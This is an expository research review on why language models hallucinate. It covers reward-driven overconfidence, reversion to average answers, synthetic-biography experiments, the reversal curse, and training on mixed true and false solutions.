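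Unlike log loss, these rewards don't favor spreading probability across several answers. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers B also earns −1.75 on average. If B is correct for 30 percent of the unfamiliar questions, always answering B earns −1.5, which is better than any mixture that includes less common letters. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model nearly certain of one answer because that answer is slightly more common.

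Kang and colleagues used the same idea to reduce errors in longer texts. Training a model to write these often involves a second network, called a reward model, that rates whether each statement is true. Some statements can be unfamiliar to the reward model too. It rated unfamiliar claims as true if all the unfamiliar examples in its training were true, and as false if they were all false. The researchers then trained a reward model whose unfamiliar examples were mostly false. When they used it to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, 64 percent of the statements in the model's biographies were true, compared with 53 percent with a standard reward model and 47 percent after fine-tuning on example texts alone.

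### Later experiments on fine-tuning

The 2025 version repeats the TriviaQA experiments with another base model, Mistral 7B, and finds the same behavior. Other groups have since confirmed parts of this result. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports that models given ordinary fine-tuning answered whether or not they had the knowledge, while models trained to say "I don't know" when they lacked it learned to abstain.

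In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel to the randomly placed labels. They split the answers in a fine-tuning dataset into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, several questions about each claim. A claim counted as known if the model recalled it consistently. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. Each set also had 1,777 other answers, but the share of known claims in those answers differed between sets. After training a model on each set, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

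| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims that evidence supported | Number of supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The training data contained the same number of refusals each time, but the model refused 214 times after one run and 4 times after another. The blind-guess hypothesis explains this well, because refusals are the usual training response to missing knowledge only if the other answers stay within what the model knows. If those answers are full of claims it doesn't know, the usual response is to make a claim anyway. But the training answers also differed somewhat in length, and Becker and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions with answer frequencies, so their result supports the hypothesis about when models abstain rather than the exact formula.

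The more cautious model also left out some true statements. On questions where the testers had replaced a noun with an invented concept, a model trained with their full method refused 79 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 51 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But only 63 percent of its refusals were justified, down from 68 percent.

Unfamiliar training examples can also damage answers to familiar questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model's tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as it eventually learns such examples. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to look for the cause. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, about some of the people, then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, subjects of study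 and universities. When all the fine-tuning questions about one of these attributes concerned people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about.

Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the person's name had weakened. Attention is how a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, draws information from earlier tokens. A model that draws less on the name relies more on the rest of the question, which is the same for every person, so it would plausibly give everyone something like the average answer. The researchers measured attention and accuracy but did not check whether the wrong answers resembled the average answer.

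### Why a network would revert to a constant

In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in networks without a separate pretraining stage. As inputs become less like the training data, the networks' predictions often move toward what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimizes average loss over the training set when the network must ignore its input. For log loss, this is the marginal distribution of the training answers.

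In the proposed explanation, each layer multiplies its input φ by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants b. Training shapes W to respond strongly to a few directions, and familiar inputs lie mostly in those directions. More of an unfamiliar input lies outside them, so the product Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further, until the constants largely determine the output. Training fits these constants to all the examples, so they produce roughly the best prediction that ignores the input.

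In the earlier example of medical notes, 50 percent of patients have blood group O, 30 percent A and 20 percent B. Suppose the constants in the last layer are the logarithms of these frequencies, and a familiar patient's name adds −2, 4 and −2 to the logits for O, A and B. The table shows how the prediction changes as this signal weakens.

| Strength of the signal | O | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
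| Full | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| One quarter | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| One tenth | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the constants were zero, the last row would be one third for each group. So a vanishing signal does not by itself produce an even spread. If a corpus gave 1 January as a placeholder birthday for many obscure people, a model with this mechanism would fall back on a distribution that peaks at 1 January.

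To test the mechanism, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. As the distortion grew, the signal in the later layers shrank, and a smaller fraction of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

The wider evidence covers eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. Networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches and blurred pictures, for example, and networks trained on skin images from one country were tested on images from another. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. Predictions were generally closer to the constant when the inputs were less familiar. The text dataset, which consists of Amazon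 reviews by new customers, provides weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, and one would expect less confident predictions on those anyway.

Many image datasets have the same number of examples of each class. On these, a network whose logits all shrink to zero and one that reverts to the marginal distribution both assign equal probability to every class, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Kang and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict a number together with a standard deviation. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted standard deviation grew toward that of the optimal constant solution, which would not happen if all outputs shrank.

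Falling back on such a constant can also lead a system to abstain more often. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each possible response to a picture: +1 for naming the correct one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network that ignored the picture, the best prediction for each class would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise, the predictions moved toward these values, and a program that chose the response with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training answers never included abstention, almost never abstained.

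### Where the explanation stops

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network, produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits and predictions farther from the constant. Networks that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant when the researchers blurred the pictures but not when they added specks of noise. The noise raised the estimated age, perhaps because the networks treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore contain a feature that the network responds to strongly. Similarly, a language model might give a confident answer instead of an average one when asked about an unknown person whose name resembles a famous person's.

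The mathematical theory covers much simpler networks, which have two classes and no constant terms except possibly in the last layer. The researchers prove that in sufficiently deep and wide networks, an input produces a strong output only if its internal signal has a component along one particular direction in each layer. They assume, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs usually lack this component. In the theory, the last layer's constant depends on the training examples that the network classifies least decisively, so it matches the marginal distribution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

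Other theoretical work finds the opposite for extreme inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that networks with the common ReLU activation function can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Such a network computes a linear function in each region of its input space, and the outermost regions extend forever, so a logit can keep growing as the input moves outward. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that for some training sets the expected output of an infinitely wide network grows without limit. Adding a single layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, keeps the expected output bounded.

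These results apply less directly to language models. A prompt is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot move outward indefinitely, and most language models normalize their layers, which bounds their outputs. But a bounded output can still be far from the average. For example, if one date's logit is 10 higher than the logits of the other 364, that date gets 98 percent of the probability.

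Normalization also complicates the explanation that models fall back on the average answer because their signals weaken, since it can scale a weak signal back up to its usual length. Kang and colleagues still saw this weakening, though, in small image networks with layer normalization. In a language model without constants in its last layer, the direction toward common tokens that Liu and colleagues found could play the role of those constants, but nobody has shown that it supplies the average answer to a particular kind of factual question.

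### The average comes first in training

Other networks learn the optimal constant solution early in training, much as the language models that Meister and colleagues studied learned overall token frequencies first. This solution is the single output that best fits the training data when the input is ignored. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained image networks to assign several labels to each picture. At first, the networks' outputs changed in the same way for every picture and approached the average of the training labels. The networks began to distinguish one picture from another only later.

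Rubruck and colleagues prove why linear networks with two layers learn the average answer first. Such a network learns the relation between inputs and outputs as a sum of separate components, and the time each component takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength in the data. A bias acts like an additional input that is the same for every example. It strengthens the component that links the average input to the average output. This component is the strongest, so the network learns it first. The proof requires the data to be symmetric, in that each example's similarities to all the examples add up to the same total, for inputs and for outputs.

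Similarity between inputs can also make a network learn the average answer early. Linear networks without bias terms skipped this phase, but image networks without them still went through it, because pictures of different digits have much in common. The phase disappeared when the researchers placed each digit in its own area of a larger image, so that the digits no longer overlapped. Factual questions of one kind also share most of their wording, so a language model could presumably learn an average answer early even without bias terms. People went through a similar phase when they spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets, at first choosing the most widely shared plants too readily.

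A network that learns the average answer first may not return to it later. As they memorize individual facts, some small language models become overconfident about people who were not in their training data.

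## Synthetic biographies: confident answers about people never seen

Researchers can seldom be sure that a model's training corpus never mentioned an obscure person, but they can avoid this problem by inventing people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. The employer determines the employer's city, but a program chose the other details independently at random, so they are arbitrary facts. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates.

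Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on a single biography of each person could recite the text but failed nearly all questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people. Rewording the biographies and shuffling their sentences let the model answer such questions. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, found a similar effect with 120,000 invented people. When tested with new wording, a model of 160 million parameters gave the complete right answer 3 percent of the time after training on one biography per person, and 81 percent of the time after training on five. Their explanation is that when each template occurs with many different answers, its wording doesn't predict any of them, so the network learns to rely on the name.

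In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted this dataset to follow a model's learning step by step. They also tested the model on people who were not in its training data.

### The no-knowledge baseline

Their standard population has 64,000 people, with names drawn from 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 last names. Each person has six attributes, and here even the current city is independent of the company. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, and the researchers reserved five of them for testing, a different five for each person. A correct answer in a test therefore shows that the model has learned the fact and not only a sentence. Every template puts the name and the kind of attribute before the value, so the probability the model gives the value can be used in place of an answer to a question.

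Zucchet and colleagues add up the log loss over the tokens of each value, then average over the six attributes. If a model has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals, its loss can at best equal the entropy of the values. They call this loss the "no knowledge" baseline. All values of an attribute are equally likely, so the attribute's entropy is the logarithm of the number of values.

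| Attribute | Possible values | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.68 |
| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

(The number of birth dates is so high because the years run from 1900 to 2100 and every month has 31 days.)

If the model's loss on members of the population is below 6.78, it must have learned something about individuals. For people outside the population, this baseline is the lowest possible expected loss, because nothing in the training data bears on their attributes. Any excess over it therefore directly measures unwarranted confidence.

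### Three phases of learning

The network is an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). It trains for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, so each person appears about 32 times, always in newly assembled wording.

In a very short first phase, the loss falls to the baseline as the model learns which values are possible and how often they occur. The loss then stays there for a long time, during which the model gets almost nobody's attributes right. It drops below the baseline only in the third phase, as the model learns which values belong to whom. The same sequence appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention.

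The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. One reason may be that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to individuals, and each person appears half as often when the population is twice as large.

Zucchet and colleagues also saved one model's attention patterns at various stages of training and trained a second model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they focused on the words that indicate the kind of attribute rather than on the name. The model thus seems to learn which words to attend to during the plateau.

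Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a much simplified transformer goes through a similar stage, in which its answers depend only on the kind of question. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the distribution of capitals over all countries. They call this the "hallucination" stage. The name fits because a sampled answer would usually be false, but the probabilities are the best available to a model that has not yet learned to use the word "France". A model on the plateau likewise gives the average answer for every person, which here is an even spread of probability over the possible answers.

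### Strangers after the plateau

To see what happens to this even spread, Zucchet and colleagues left 16,000 people out of the training data and measured the model's loss on them throughout training. Shortly after the plateau ended, the loss on people in the training data fell below the baseline, while the loss on the held-out people rose above it. The model had begun to concentrate its probability on particular birthplaces, companies and majors for people it had never seen, at the same time as it learned facts about the others.

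The model was less confident about people it had not seen in training. On average, its most probable token had a lower probability, and the whole distribution had a higher entropy, than for people it had seen. Its confidence therefore still partly distinguishes the two groups, and Zucchet and colleagues conclude that one could detect these hallucinations to some extent.

As when a model favors one birthday, the extra confidence cannot have much changed the model's accuracy on people it had not seen, because any guess at a major has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The model's false answers first came from sampling an even spread of majors and later from unwarranted confidence.

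The result also does not conflict with the symmetry argument, which allows a network's most likely answer to differ for each person it has not seen. Zucchet and colleagues describe these measurements as a preliminary exploration and used a single random seed. But the five seeds of their main experiment gave very similar learning curves, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Fine-tuning on new people

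This overconfidence makes it harder to teach the model about new people later. When the researchers fine-tuned the trained model only on biographies of new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original population within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The loss was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial loss.

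Fine-tuning on people who were already in the model's training data did not cause this damage. In one experiment, the training data covered 8,000 people often and 120,000 people rarely. The model correctly answered about half of the questions about the rarely covered people, and further training on that group raised its accuracy to almost 70 percent.

Dang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on unknown people, attributed the damage to weaker attention to names. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that attention changed very little. They also reproduced the collapse in a small network that had no attention layers and stored pairs of random vectors. They therefore suspect that new associations overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that seem to store most facts.

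### Names made of familiar parts

The proposed reason other networks revert to the optimal constant solution is that unfamiliar inputs produce weak internal signals. The strangers here may not be unfamiliar in that sense, because their names come from the same lists as everyone else's. Each first name belongs to about 71 members of the population and each last name to about 64. By chance, roughly one stranger in five shares two of the three names, in the same positions, with at least one member. Every token in a stranger's name can therefore produce a strong signal, and the network may answer with the attributes of people with similar names. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which training examples influence the prediction for a given stranger.

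*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of word learning, tested a transformer on nouns whose embeddings had received no training. The model's internal states for different new nouns were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), and so were its predictions. When the researchers gave the new nouns the embeddings of familiar ones, the similarity fell to 0.735, about the same as among familiar nouns. A new name made of familiar parts is closer to this second case.

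This could explain how a network arrives at a confident answer about a stranger. It doesn't explain why training fails to correct the habit.

### A population without newcomers

One possible reason for this confidence is that the model trains on a fixed set of 64,000 people. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Zucchet and colleagues did not test it in isolation. Each step draws 128 people at random, so about 63 percent of the population have appeared after 500 steps, and only about three people have not appeared after 5,000. From then on, practically every training example is about someone the model has already seen. Its predictions for unseen people have almost no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent does little to keep them spread evenly across the possible answers.

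A person's six attributes contain about 59 bits of information, and storing them lowers a model's loss. To treat strangers differently from members, the model would also need something like a record of which of the 810 million possible names belong to the population. That record would take about 15 more bits per person, and in a closed population it does not lower the loss. For one of their proofs, Kalai and colleagues construct an ideal learner that memorizes the answer to every question it has seen. For any other question, it assigns the right probability to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the possible answers. This learner has the record by construction, whereas a network would have to learn it.

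In the fine-tuning experiments of Kang and colleagues, by contrast, half of the multiple-choice training questions were unfamiliar to the model, so training favored learning both an average answer and a cue for when to give it. Ordinary web text also keeps introducing people who have not appeared earlier in training, which would be consistent with the good calibration of some large base models.

### What newcomers would change

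Suppose a model cannot distinguish newcomers from members and retrieves a single memorized major for each name. If a share s of the biographies are about newcomers, the memorized major is correct with probability (1 − s) + s/100. Log loss is lowest when the model gives that major exactly this probability and spreads the rest over the other 99 majors.

| Share of newcomers in training | Best probability for the remembered major | Expected loss on strangers (nats) | Excess over the baseline of 4.61 |
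| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.990 | 9.12 | 4.51 |
| 3% | 0.970 | 8.03 | 3.43 |
| 10% | 0.901 | 6.84 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 0.505 | 5.25 | 0.65 |

When 3 percent of the training biographies describe people new to the model, this model is perfectly calibrated over the training biographies as a whole, but it still assigns 97 percent probability to its answers about unseen people, and only 1 percent of those answers are correct. Including a small share of new people in training therefore does little to reduce overconfidence unless the model also learns to distinguish them from people it has seen.

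The most direct evidence against the closed-population explanation comes from Zucchet and colleagues, who report that enlarging the population progressively during training did not significantly change their measures of hallucination. But each person they add appears many times. In a standard run of about two million biographies, the first appearances of 64,000 people make up only 3 percent, regardless of when each person is added. The result counts against the idea that any inflow of new people is enough to prevent overconfidence, but much less against the idea that a large inflow of people who appear only once would help.

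It also suggests that recognizing newcomers is hard for the network. In the 3 percent case, a model that recognized them perfectly would lower its average loss on majors by about 0.13 nats, a worthwhile gain once it has memorized most of the population.

The fine-tuning results fit the explanation a little better. When training switched entirely to new people, the loss on the original population rose to near the baseline, as expected if training had pushed the model back toward the average answer for everybody. However, overwritten memories could produce the same rise. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on one group of people after another. Later groups were easier to learn, until the falling learning rate slowed training, but the model also forgot earlier groups faster. These runs tracked the groups in the training sequence, so they don't show whether the model became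 less confident about people outside all of them.

### Errors that remain when strangers are plentiful

An experiment with random strings gives reason to doubt that training on new people could remove the overconfidence entirely. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether a string of 15 letters was one of 15,145 random strings that they had designated as facts. The other training examples were non-facts, drawn from about 10²¹ possible strings, so the same one almost never appeared twice. Log loss penalized any confidence that these were facts, but the models still gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts.

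Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among the possible strings, the best use of a limited memory is to give all facts and some non-facts the same high confidence, and the remaining non-facts zero. If the model can store b bits per fact, a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the non-facts get high confidence, which is a quarter of them at 2 bits and about one in 1,000 at 10 bits. A confidence threshold cannot remove these errors without also rejecting the facts.

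The model in the biography experiment probably had enough capacity to store the biographies. Guo and Li estimate that their small transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 44 million parameters could hold 88 million bits, while the attributes of 64,000 people plus a record of their names amount to about 5 million. When Guo and Li instead fine-tuned a pretrained model by training a small set of added parameters, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, but even 0.17 bits per parameter would have been enough for the biographies.

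A model trained on the web has far more to store, and facts about obscure people compete for space with everything else. Even if training constantly introduced new people, such a model might still answer confidently about some people it has never seen. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adding people without adding neurons would bring the internal representations of different names closer together, making unseen people harder to distinguish from those in the training data.

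### An experiment that could decide

Other recent work varies the mixture of old and new material but measures something else. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) has the closest training setup. It mixed synthetic biographies into web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The biographies were repeated several times during training, while the web text was not used up even once, so the models were trained on a fixed set of people alongside a stream of new text. When the biographies made up a small share of the mixture, the training needed to recall them grew exponentially, or even faster, with the inverse of that share. This result covers recall of people in the data, not predictions about people absent from it. Dang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues varied the amount of unknown material only in fine-tuning.

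A cleaner test would keep the 64,000 people with 32 biographies each and add biographies of other people who appear exactly once. The added people's names would have to come from the same lists as the originals, or the network could distinguish them by their unusual tokens. A control run would replace the added biographies with unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of the added people from that of longer training. Both models would then be tested on the same set of people, who appear in neither training set.

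If the closed-population explanation is right, the excess loss on strangers should fall as the share of newcomers grows. The table above roughly estimates the effect for a network that recognizes nobody, and a network that learns to recognize newcomers should do better. If newcomers stopped appearing halfway through training, the overconfidence should return. The explanation would be wrong if half of all biographies were about newcomers and the model still recalled the original population well, but its excess loss on strangers was as high as in the control run.

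A similar test is possible on real text, because the Pythia models were trained only on the Pile, a public corpus in which anyone can count how often a name occurs. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) used such counts to check its invented entities, sampling 1,000 real and invented ones for each kind of fact. The median real entity occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented one occurred at most twice. Using names checked this way, researchers could test Pythia's published checkpoints to see whether its predictions for unfamiliar people narrow as it learns about real ones. If they narrowed as sharply as in the biography experiment, despite all the new names in the Pile, a steady supply of new people would protect against this narrowing less than the explanation assumes.

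## Facts in the corpus that a model cannot tell from false ones

No training text mentioned the strangers in the biography experiment, so the model could not learn about them. But a corpus can contain the answer to a question and still leave the trained model no more likely to give that answer than a false one. This happens when the text states a fact in one order and the question reverses that order, or when the text mixes true and false answers without marking which are true.

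### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The statements always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. A further 30 celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then tested the model with new prompts in both directions, using greedy decoding.

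| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50.0 percent figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Guessing at random among the 30 names in the first group would give the right answer 3.3 percent of the time.

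Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the correct name had gained some probability without becoming the top answer. They prompted the model with descriptions from the name-first group and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name from the fine-tuning data. Across four model sizes with three seeds each, none of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name's average log-probability was slightly lower.

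The correct name was therefore no more likely than a wrong one. A name typically had a log-probability of about −10.5, or one chance in 36,000 if the logarithms are natural. An even spread over the 30 names would have given each one −3.4, so nearly all the probability was on other outputs.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed descriptions in training, whichever description it was given. When it had to choose between the correct name and three random wrong ones, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected by chance.

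This resembles falling back on an average answer. In the training data, 60 names followed a description and the 30 name-first names never did. A model that ignored the description would do best to give each of the 60 names a probability of 1/60 and the other 30 zero. It would then give all the correct answers the same probability, but be too confident that the answer is not among them. This might also explain the slight deficit in 11 of the 12 runs, if some of the random names came from the other groups.

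### Why the loss leaves the reverse direction open

For the text "A is B", the loss of a left-to-right model is

−ln P(A) − ln P(B | "A is"),

leaving aside the word "is". Training therefore raises the probability of A at the start of a statement and of B after A. The probability of A after "B is" does not appear in the formula. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains the asymmetry in the same way.

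Shared parameters don't connect the two directions, although they could, as they connect one person's birthday with another's. Berglund and colleagues suggest this is because an update on "A is B" may change the network's internal representation of A to include information about B, but leave the representation of B unchanged. Changing both would make sense, but the update is what they call "myopic", since it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

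The training data imply the answer to the reversed question, but they don't imply the missing birthday. Writers often vary the order of a sentence, so once "A is B" has appeared, "B is A" is more likely to appear. To minimize expected loss on new text, a model would therefore have to give A a high probability after "B is" rather than spread probability evenly over the possible answers. Models can make this inference when the statement is in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues put the whole dataset into the prompt instead of training on it, the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly.

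Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, trained on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", gives every wife in the data exactly the same probability when asked who Bob's wife is. Such a model amounts to a table of weights from each input word to each output word. Training on the sentence about Alice raises the weight from Alice to Bob. The model's answer about Bob's wife depends on the weight from Bob to Alice, and gradient descent leaves that weight equal to the weights from Bob to the other wives. No wife's name was an answer in this training data, so none has the advantage that some names had in the celebrity experiment.

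### Remedies and exceptions

Ma and colleagues broke the tie by adding sentences that contain no information about who is married to whom, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These raise the weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Together with the weight from Alice to Bob, that makes three positive cells in a two-by-two table of weights. Gradient descent tends toward the simplest table that fits the data (the one with the smallest nuclear norm), and in that table the fourth cell, from Bob to Alice, is positive too.

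They also tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, with 100 invented couples. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50 percent, but only when they repeated each fact six times and reworded the extra sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". With the original wording, the model never learned the reverse. The new wording also shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", so it contains more information than the theory suggests. Accuracy reached nearly 100 percent when the "names" were single-token numbers and fell to 10 percent for three-token names.

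*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) also reports that names make reversal harder. Wang and Sun replaced each entity's name with a single embedding of its own, then trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the facts they had seen in only one direction, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Berglund and colleagues had also included facts in both orders, but their models did not learn to reverse the others, although they trained for far fewer steps.

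Wang and Sun conjecture that a network represents a person one way when the name is in its input and another way when it predicts the name, so it cannot connect the two. They also suspect that learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about others with similar names.

Most other remedies train the model to predict the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. Adding these to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on the celebrity questions almost to the level reached by putting the dataset in the prompt.

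Models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text also do better at reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that one of them, GLM, reached about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that filling in blanks helps only if training makes the first entity a prediction target, and that the networks seem to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some reversal failures remain even when a model can attend to words on both sides.

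Ordinary text sometimes enables a model to reverse a fact. Lampinen and colleagues found that models reversed facts at above-chance rates after plain fine-tuning when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. *RECALL* (2025) reports that repeated passages in pretraining text can help a model recall earlier words from later ones.

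### The gap in larger models

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

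The gap was smaller in later models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply the fact when given the original passage up to that point. Of the facts that passed this check, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the source and 74 percent when the order was reversed. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the difficulty is in recalling it.

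The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When the correct name is among the options, a model can go from the name to the description, which is the direction it learned. A model that reasons first could likewise suggest several names and check each one. Pretraining text may also state many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so these results don't show that models now learn the reverse of a fact from text that states it in only one order.

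### True and false solutions in one corpus

A corpus can answer a question directly without settling it, if it gives more than one answer. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers (3.5 million to 86 million parameters) on step-by-step solutions to math problems. Some solutions were correct and others were wrong, and none were labeled as either. Krestnikov corrupted the wrong ones in different ways. Random corruption put one plausible slip, such as a changed sign, at a random step. Coherent corruption applied the same false rule to every wrong solution of a given type. One rule calculates a × b as a × (b − 1), so 10 × 5 always comes out as 40.

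Krestnikov tested each model on new problems, each paired with a correct and a wrong solution, and calculated the average loss per character on each solution. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution has the lower loss, so chance is 50 percent. The table gives averages over four runs of the smallest model.

| Correct solutions in the corpus | Pair accuracy, random errors | Pair accuracy, coherent errors |
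| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83% | 47% |
| 40% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 69% | 10% |

With random errors, pair accuracy was still 67 percent when only a tenth of the solutions were correct. With coherent errors, the model favored whichever system was more common. This pattern held in larger models. At 86 million parameters, with correct and incorrect solutions equally common, pair accuracy was 89 percent with random errors and 51 percent with coherent ones.

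Krestnikov argues that minimizing log loss is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the corpus. A few rules describe all the correct solutions, while each random error needs its own description. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so training favors the true rule only if it appears more often in the corpus.

### What pair accuracy rewards

A simpler account explains much of the same evidence. Suppose half the solutions to a kind of problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among N false rules that give different answers. Log loss is lowest when the model matches these frequencies, assigning probability 1/2 to the correct solution and 1/(2N) to each wrong one. Krestnikov ran this experiment with up to ten false rules per problem type.

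| False rules | Best probability, correct solution | Best probability, each wrong solution | Pair accuracy if frequencies match | Measured pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% (tie) | 46.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 100% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 100% | 88.3% |

With ten false rules, a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would assign a higher probability to the correct solution in every pair, but would still give a wrong solution half the time when sampled. High pair accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model gives the truth more probability than its share of the corpus, since accuracy may be high only because the falsehoods divide their share among themselves. This account predicts the large jump in accuracy between one false rule and two. The slower rise afterward could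 be because a small model distinguishes 0.50 from 0.05 more reliably than 0.50 from 0.25.

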